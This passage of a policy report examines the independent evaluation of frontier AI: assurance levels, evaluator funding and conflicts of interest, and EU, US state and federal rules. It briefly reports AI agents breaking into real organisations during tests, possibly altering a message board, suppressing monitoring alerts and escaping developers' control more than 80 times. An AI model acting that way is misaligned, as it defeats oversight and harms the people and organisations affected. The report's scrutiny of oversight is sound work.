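A reader of any of these reviews has to trust both METR and any information METR accepted from the company without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this reliance on the company explicit. An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, while the three access levels described earlier specify what an evaluator can see. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, so the scale is not wholly independent of the group it is applied to here.

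The last column of the table spells out what each level means for a reader.

| Level | What auditors do | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | That the information is accurate and leaves out nothing important, and that the rest of the company poses no hidden problem |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | The statements that auditors still can't check |
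| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company has not deceived the auditors in a way their checks would miss |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result | The auditors' own skill and honesty |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments used only public information and products. Developers who gave more access did so under individual contracts that let them influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Under such contracts, an auditor can't easily look for information the company left out.

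AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, auditors would need to know that the company's records are complete and unaltered, and that the model they examined is the one in use. The Hugging Face investigators had OpenAI's cooperation but could not rule out that agents had altered the message board. Secure enclaves could eventually let auditors prove which model they tested, but the tools for examining a large model's internals inside an enclave are still at the trial stage.

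Higher assurance would also require continuous monitoring, because a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research on these problems. They also want the leading developers to try AAL-3 methods before AAL-4.

By this scale, METR's review of the 2025 pilot rates AAL-1, although some of its access points towards AAL-2. METR read internal documents, obtained further evidence on request and was able to approach employees privately. But it depended heavily on Anthropic's word. It interviewed only one employee and could not verify the estimates of training computation. The mistaken answer about the chain of thought was discovered only because Anthropic investigated its own records. The review also covered only sabotage by two models and their near relatives, and left out other risks that a company-wide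 audit would cover, such as misuse by customers.

The October 2026 review ranks lower within AAL-1, even though METR wrote it a year later, because METR saw only the report. The November review comes closest to AAL-2. METR could test Anthropic's account against extensive internal data, but only for the risks from automated research.

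## Who pays the evaluators and who may publish

Even an honest, careful evaluator can produce a report that is too favorable to the developer. Developers choose most of the outsiders who test their unreleased models, set the limits of the work, sometimes approve the text of the report, and in some cases pay for the work. Removing one of these influences can leave the others in place. METR, for example, takes no fee, but it can't test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access.

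### Six kinds of influence

Payment is the most familiar source of pressure on evaluators. An evaluator makes many small judgements, such as whether an odd result deserves another week of work or whether a problem counts as minor or significant. If an evaluator that depends on fees settles each doubt in the client's favour, its report can be too mild overall even though every sentence is defensible. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that auditors who criticise a company have to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

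Free model credits let an evaluator run a model without paying for the computing. They influence which models the evaluator studies, because it will know less about developers that don't provide them. They also give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers that do. NPR found a report in which METR acknowledged that free use and work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

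A developer can also influence the result without pressuring anyone, by choosing the evaluator. Suppose five honest groups use different methods and would estimate the chance that a model can carry out some attack at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A developer that knows which groups tend to give low estimates can invite the first and publish its sincere estimate of 10%, although the average across all five is 30%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

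Whoever sets the scope of an evaluation decides what the report can cover. The Hugging Face investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, so they could not criticise either in their report. A hurried reader may mistake the lack of criticism for approval.

If a developer has the right to approve publication and blocks the two worst of twelve reports, the public gets the wrong picture even though the other ten are honest. Evaluators may also soften their wording in advance to avoid an argument. Anthropic let METR publish three critical reviews in 2026 that it could have vetoed, but the public can't tell how many reports a developer has blocked.

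The prospect of future access can influence even an evaluator that refuses money, because losing access to the next model means losing the work. The prospect of a job influences individual staff. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still hold shares that they can't yet sell. Friendships matter too. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff.

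### Where the money comes from

Evaluators have settled on quite different policies about developers' money.

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other terms and ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment for risk assessments, but free credits | Refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for fair market pay | Accepts no pay that depends on the result, and no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates; excludes staff with a financial interest |
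| SecureBio | Asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing in other cases | Accepts no pay that depends on the result; states in every public report whether it received funding |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic pays for its embedded work | Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and SecureBio's published principles set out each organisation's terms. METR gets its money mainly from donations. Its supporters include foundations, pooled charitable funds, the UK's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

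In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, taken from METR's latest tax filing. The two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may spread a commitment over several years. For example, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative in October 2024, more than the total contributions METR reported for that year. METR's resources have clearly grown a lot, but its annual budget may not have grown fivefold.

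An evaluator funded by donors is independent of the companies but not neutral, because donors can influence findings too. People who give to METR because they fear that humanity will lose control of AI may lose interest if it keeps reporting that the danger is small. METR therefore has some incentive to find risks, as well as to stay friendly with the companies. Its reviews of Anthropic don't suggest that donors swayed its findings, since each one accepted that catastrophic risk was low.

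Accenture has the most conventional conflict of interest. It earns money as Anthropic's products spread, while Faculty tests the safeguards on Anthropic's models. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the overlap. In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts it also audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Nobody has accused Accenture of anything similar, but the two roles create the same temptation to overlook problems.

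Investors are also putting money into the field. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. That is more than half of what METR raised, but Vals AI's tests mostly help business customers choose the model that does their work best. Its growth adds little to the supply of people who can test whether models would commit sabotage or help with weapons.

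### Capacity

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the leading developers employ thousands. METR's list of updates for 2026, up to early November, includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two attempts to defeat companies' monitoring systems and two evaluations of models before release. METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach, opened an inquiry at Anthropic and placed six people there.

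More money won't fix the shortage quickly, because few people have the skills. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone expert enough has probably crossed paths with the companies during their career. Short notice also makes staffing harder. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often learn only 10 to 14 days ahead that they can test a model. To respond in time, a group has to keep people free or take them off other work.

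Some tests are also expensive to run. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether models can exploit them. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. One developer suggested the cheaper option of letting the model look for new flaws on the open internet. But models had already broken into real organisations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access.

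*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a field concentrated in well-resourced places. Evaluators from poorer countries rarely take part in studies of AI's social effects, which rarely cover those countries either. Donating more to the established groups would not change this.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to submit reports from private environmental auditors, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. They picked 233 plants at random for the new system, which had four features:

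- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

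Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which is good evidence that incentives caused much of the dishonesty. But the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

The finding about choice and payment is a serious warning for AI, where developers usually choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. The repeat measurements could be adapted to AI by having a second group rerun a random sample of the first group's tests. This would use scarce staff and testing time, but evaluators who expected such checks would have a reason to be careful.

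Other parts of the Gujarat example don't transfer well to AI. A second inspector can take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Two competent evaluators can disagree about a model because they used different prompts or software, and there is no known right answer to check their results against. Gujarat's regulator also required the audits and could punish polluters, whereas an AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could withdraw from a voluntary scheme.

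Another difference is that the Gujarat auditors reported false numbers, and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. The trial therefore doesn't show how strongly the same incentives affect people who report their measurements honestly but have to interpret them. Koivula and Tlaie cite research that found such incentives systematically push financial auditors, whose work depends more on judgement, towards results that suit management.

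### The case for developers paying

Developers can pay evaluators immediately, while a government has to find a budget and run a tender. Anthropic said it funded Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. It also said that independent evaluation had no settled funding system, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Developers' money also helps evaluators keep experts who could work for a developer instead. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be paid a fair price, as they would be in larger, better-established industries. A company that lacks expertise in some area has reason to want an accurate answer, because a missed danger could cost it far more than the evaluation did.

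Evaluators also lack an alternative to funding from AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's recent $71 million fundraising weakens that claim for METR, but less famous groups can't count on raising that much. It is also odd for charities to cover the safety costs of companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars.

These are good arguments for charging developers, but they still hold if someone else chooses who gets the money. Developers usually both pay and choose because they sign the contract, and most reform proposals try to separate the two roles.

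### Pooled money, public money and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors itself. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They compare it to average audit fees of large US companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors share resources. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

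Under the formula, a developer that rents its computing power could pay much less than one that builds its own data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund and provide the first money. That would be quick, but the developers would help shape the body meant to be independent of them. As long as contributions are voluntary, a company can also stop paying after a bad report.

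Evaluators can avoid depending on developers by taking public money, and some private evaluators already receive it. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that won a three-year European Commission contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio will supply ready-made biology tests, design new ones and measure how human experts perform for comparison. But a government that wants its national AI industry to win may not welcome an alarming report, and a three-year contract can expire just as the evaluator's findings become inconvenient.

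Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from picking the mildest one. Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, which the AI field doesn't have. A biology group can't take over a hacking test, so the draw would have to be within each speciality, perhaps among two or three groups. Each group would need security clearance from every developer and time to learn unfamiliar systems.

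Koivula and Tlaie suggest instead that assessors rotate, each leaving a company after a set period. They acknowledge that long partnerships can be more efficient. In its repeated reviews of Anthropic, for example, METR could check whether the company had dealt with earlier criticisms. A new reviewer would have to learn that history first, but might also question things that METR had come to accept.

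### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. As SecureBio applies it, AEF-1 covers five things:

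- **Access:** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one that will go on sale, asks for another without filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was inadequate.
- **Conflicts of interest:** It discloses funding and other ties, and does not let developers control its research.
- **Autonomy:** It chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
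- **Transparency:** It describes the tests, the settings, the versions of the model and the period of access.
- **Sensitive information:** Developers can point out confidential business information for removal, but can't use redactions to hide poor results. SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

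AEF-1 is cheap and already in use, but it relies heavily on disclosure. SecureBio had only a few days to assess Astra, so it narrowed the assessment and told readers it had done so. Readers could then discount the results accordingly, but following the standard did not get SecureBio more time. If SecureBio had refused to test on that schedule, the public might have had no independent biology test.

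The standard can also conflict with the terms evaluators accept. Anthropic has the right to approve SecureBio's current review before publication, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against hiding unfavourable findings, unless SecureBio treats reviewing a document differently from testing a model.

Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. That would have revealed the Accenture overlap without a journalist having to find it, but would not have removed it. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. These are a greater burden than disclosure because they shrink an already small pool of experts, and someone has to support a specialist who can't take the best-paid job. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees is less of a burden on METR, though it may turn away money from people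 who sincerely want more scrutiny of their employers.

### Accreditation and legal protection

Customers and governments have no reliable way to tell a competent evaluator from a bad one. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, said in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that accreditation is the first thing he would build. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates for auditors, with endorsements for specialities. They also propose a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which does the same for the auditors of US companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

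An overseer could punish lenient auditors, which disclosure can't do. But accreditation could lock in today's methods or reward paperwork. Fathom notes that traditional auditors understand evidence and independence, AI researchers understand how models fail, and neither group has all the necessary skills. Rules written around the habits of large accounting firms could exclude small research groups that are better at finding problems. Fathom is campaigning for government-licensed verifiers, so it has a stake in the argument. California has already created a registry of AI auditors.

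One legal risk for evaluators is being held liable when a model they evaluated favourably harms someone. It is largely unresolved whether the evaluator, the developer or the business using the model is liable. Fathom argues that this uncertainty discourages people from entering the field. Brown wants specialist insurance to cover the risk, but insurers have little basis for setting a price.

The other risk is that researchers who test public models without an invitation can lose their accounts or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a safe harbour to protect them, under which a developer promises not to sue or ban people for good-faith research, or the law prevents it from doing so. A safe harbour would weaken the developer's influence in several ways, because an uninvited researcher needs no contract, and the developer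 chooses neither the research question nor the text of the report.

A legal safe harbour for researchers is hard to design because a criminal looking for a jailbreak behaves much like a researcher looking for one. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would keep legal consequences for harm caused by careless testing. The narrower the protection, the more it favours recognised organisations over unknown researchers, who are the easiest to threaten. Even a broad safe harbour would cover only what outsiders can already access, so anyone who wants to examine an unreleased model, its training records or its monitoring would still need the developer's permission.

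## What laws and government agreements require

In most of the world, a developer can legally refuse every outside evaluator. Governments that have acted have mostly required developers to publish information about their own testing. Only a few rules require developers to give outside evaluators access. These rules differ in which developers they cover, who evaluates, how much the evaluator may see, and the penalty for refusing.

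### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers in force. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. The Act itself allows the developer's own staff to do all the testing.

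The European Commission can bring in outsiders if it isn't satisfied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules in three ways:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through an interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code.
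3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Under Article 92, a public authority chooses the evaluator and the developer can't veto the choice, which addresses two of the problems described earlier. But the Commission decides when to use this power, and nothing guarantees that it will examine a given model before release. It would also have to recruit experts from the same small pool as everyone else. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it gives regulators much less power over a model that a company uses only in-house, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach.

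The Commission sent its first binding information requests in August 2026. These requests could be more useful day to day than evaluations. METR had to trust OpenAI's answers to its checklist, but the Commission can fine a company for giving a false or misleading answer, even if the company has broken no other rule.

Routine outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, with the two exceptions mentioned earlier. To use the first exception, a developer has to show that the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, and it makes that comparison itself. To use the second, it has to look for evaluators early, for instance through a public call, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

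The Code requires only that access and time be appropriate to the risk and the test. Its figure of 20 business days is a guide, not a fixed minimum, so a developer that allows ten can argue that ten were enough. The AI Office then has to judge a technical dispute after the testing is over.

For models already on sale, the Code's signatories agree to give some independent researchers free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards, and not to sue researchers who test in good faith. This resembles the safe harbour that researchers have sought since 2024. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but they can propose their own way of doing so.

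### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that includes how much outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks.

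A developer could apparently satisfy the second rule by reporting that no outsider took part. The law also sets no minimum for how much access or time an evaluator gets. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The state can still seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that overstates its outside scrutiny risks a penalty.

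Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is unusual because most rules take effect only when a model reaches customers. The law does not give the office a right to test the models.

SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who took the same concern to METR would need protection from another law or from METR's contract. This is a serious gap given the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

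California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates the registry of AI auditors mentioned earlier. The registry makes auditors easier to find and check, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to designate private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. In that version, developers would volunteer for certification in exchange for some protection in lawsuits.

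New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside scrutiny and will require annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because a developer may release several models between audits.

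Other states may follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, will reintroduce a bill requiring published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. He withdrew an earlier version this year.

### The White House Accord

The US has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI), along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". The signatories also promised independent evaluations, but a company that fails to arrange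 one faces no legal penalty.

Even without a statute, the US government can influence releases. OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 release with a restricted preview at the government's request. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Officials can therefore put strong pressure on developers without any published rule on what evidence justifies a restriction, who has to supply that evidence or when the restriction ends.

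### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would supply such rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which developers | Required outside check |
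|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

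The audit would check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, although federal regulations would set minimum contents for frameworks. In the assessment, the licensed verifier, called an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the company's protections reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain harmful acts without human oversight, or a model evading control. Protections are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

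That standard is hard to apply. Suppose a verifier puts the chance of an accident that kills a million people at one in 10,000. The expected loss is 100 lives, and a developer could reply that its model will save more than that by speeding up medical research. Groups like METR and SecureBio measure dangerous abilities but have no comparable method for forecasting a model's medical or economic benefits. A developer could also use an optimistic forecast to justify a risk that most people would refuse to take.

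The access terms are better than those most evaluators have negotiated. A verifier could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, and a developer that broke the rules could have to pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Under these terms, the Hugging Face investigators would not have had to wait so long for transcripts. But the summary lists documents, not versions of the model. A verifier that wanted to fine-tune a model or read its activations might have to rely on the regulations or argue that it could not do its assessment without that access.

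The definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer could let evaluators test it early without triggering the duties that come with a release.

### Who could become a verifier

Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would license verifiers. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. Verifiers would report their funding sources and audit their own personnel and leadership for conflicts of interest.

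A strict definition of independence could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, because even METR uses free credits from developers and many evaluators have worked for a developer. But a loose one would let government-licensed verifiers keep the old conflicts of interest. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

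Very large developers would still hire their own verifiers, which leaves them some room to look for a lenient one. To discourage leniency, the bill would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would then have a strong reason to record every doubt, and they might bury important findings under dozens of minor recommendations to protect themselves.

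The developer could pay the auditor for the annual audit, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. This would rule out an auditor that owns shares in its client. The rule's effect would depend largely on whether it also covered commercial partnerships such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises the more practical problem that the bill gives this office many duties but does little to establish it. The office would write the licensing rules, issue the licences, decide what counts as a substantial change to a model, review the coverage thresholds, handle confidential incident reports, collect fees and advise on emergency orders. The official in charge appears in the bill's list of definitions, as an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days, and an office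 still hiring would probably miss that deadline or copy existing industry practice.

### Emergency orders and Anthropic's alternative

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

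Under the bill, an evaluator's finding could lead directly to a binding order, but only in an emergency. If a risk is serious but not imminent, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit informal pressure on those grounds.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require independent evaluations and the same 72-hour report. According to CNA's account of Politico's reporting, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, whereas under the Act the Secretary issues the order first and the developer challenges it afterwards.

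A judge would help protect a company from an administration that wanted to punish it for political reasons. Anthropic has reason to care because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced the suspension in June. But a court hearing takes time, and the Hugging Face attack lasted only about two and a half days. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

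Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, outlined a governance framework in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent audits would have to confirm that developers met federal safety standards before they released covered models. Developers would also have to give qualified testers the access they needed to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. The phrase "access needed" is open to dispute, but it ties access to the evaluator's task rather than to what the developer is willing to share.

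### Federal law against state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kinds of law it had in mind.

Industry groups want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at the debate Keith covered that conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses most. His argument is fair for AI law in general but weaker for frontier safety laws, which place their heaviest duties only on very large companies. At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should match the strongest state protections.

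Trahan has since moved towards Butler's position. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

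The bill's prospects are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November. But as of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, so a new law will probably need either his signature or many Republican votes.

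Until Congress acts, the state laws stand, although the administration is trying to weaken them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a White House framework, a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, and a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. None of these is a statute, and Butler argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

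### Access by agreement in Britain

The British government said in July 2024 that it intended to legislate on the most powerful models, but the UK AI Security Institute still depends on agreements with developers, as CAISI does in the US.

Agreements have given evaluators considerable access, including AISI's wide-ranging tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and a look at classifier scores. Engineers may also talk more freely to a partner than to an inspector who can fine their employer, so a law that replaced this cooperation with formal requests could leave AISI knowing less.

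But agreements haven't given AISI enough time to test models. It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. Agreements also don't cover developers that decline to take part, and AISI can't compel them. A developer that cooperates now could withdraw after a damaging report, so AISI has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a private evaluator. A power to compel access, used only when a developer refuses, could fix this without disturbing the existing partnerships.

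### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Authorities can also obtain information that no evaluator could get by negotiating. A regulator can demand documents, a legislative committee can summon witnesses, and each side in a lawsuit can require the other to hand over records and answer questions under oath. California's case against OpenAI is the most important example so far.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September. He then extended it to other incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring.

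In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI admitted in the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, and no court has tested either. Either way, the invited investigators could not have produced the larger figure, because their agreement with OpenAI covered one breach and less than three weeks.

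The state also alleges that OpenAI responded to a subpoena with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes the state's overall account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

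He has a point, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into real organisations during tests. But the case also concerns what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, and other companies' incidents don't settle that issue.

Bonta sued under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which suggests a state can act without an AI statute. The FRONTIER Act would leave such laws in place. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Prosecutors could argue for a much higher count, but the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

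California has its own conflict of interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in industry venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but the state's financial interest could make it more willing to settle.

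Legal compulsion works best for getting records that already exist. A subpoena can force a company to hand over an incident log, but it can't show what a model would do in a new situation. Lawyers also need technical help to know which records to request. Lawsuits are slow, and courts can keep trade secrets sealed, so the public may learn little for years.

Lawsuits may also discourage openness. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's reports against it, including a report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may decide to write less down or keep evaluators away from anything a court could later demand. A clear duty to report incidents would reduce this problem because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

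Lau and colleagues report that congressional Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January their committee chairs will control subpoenas. A new cross-party House caucus on AI safety also intends to assess the causes of serious incidents, but it has no subpoena power and would depend on its members' contacts.

### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

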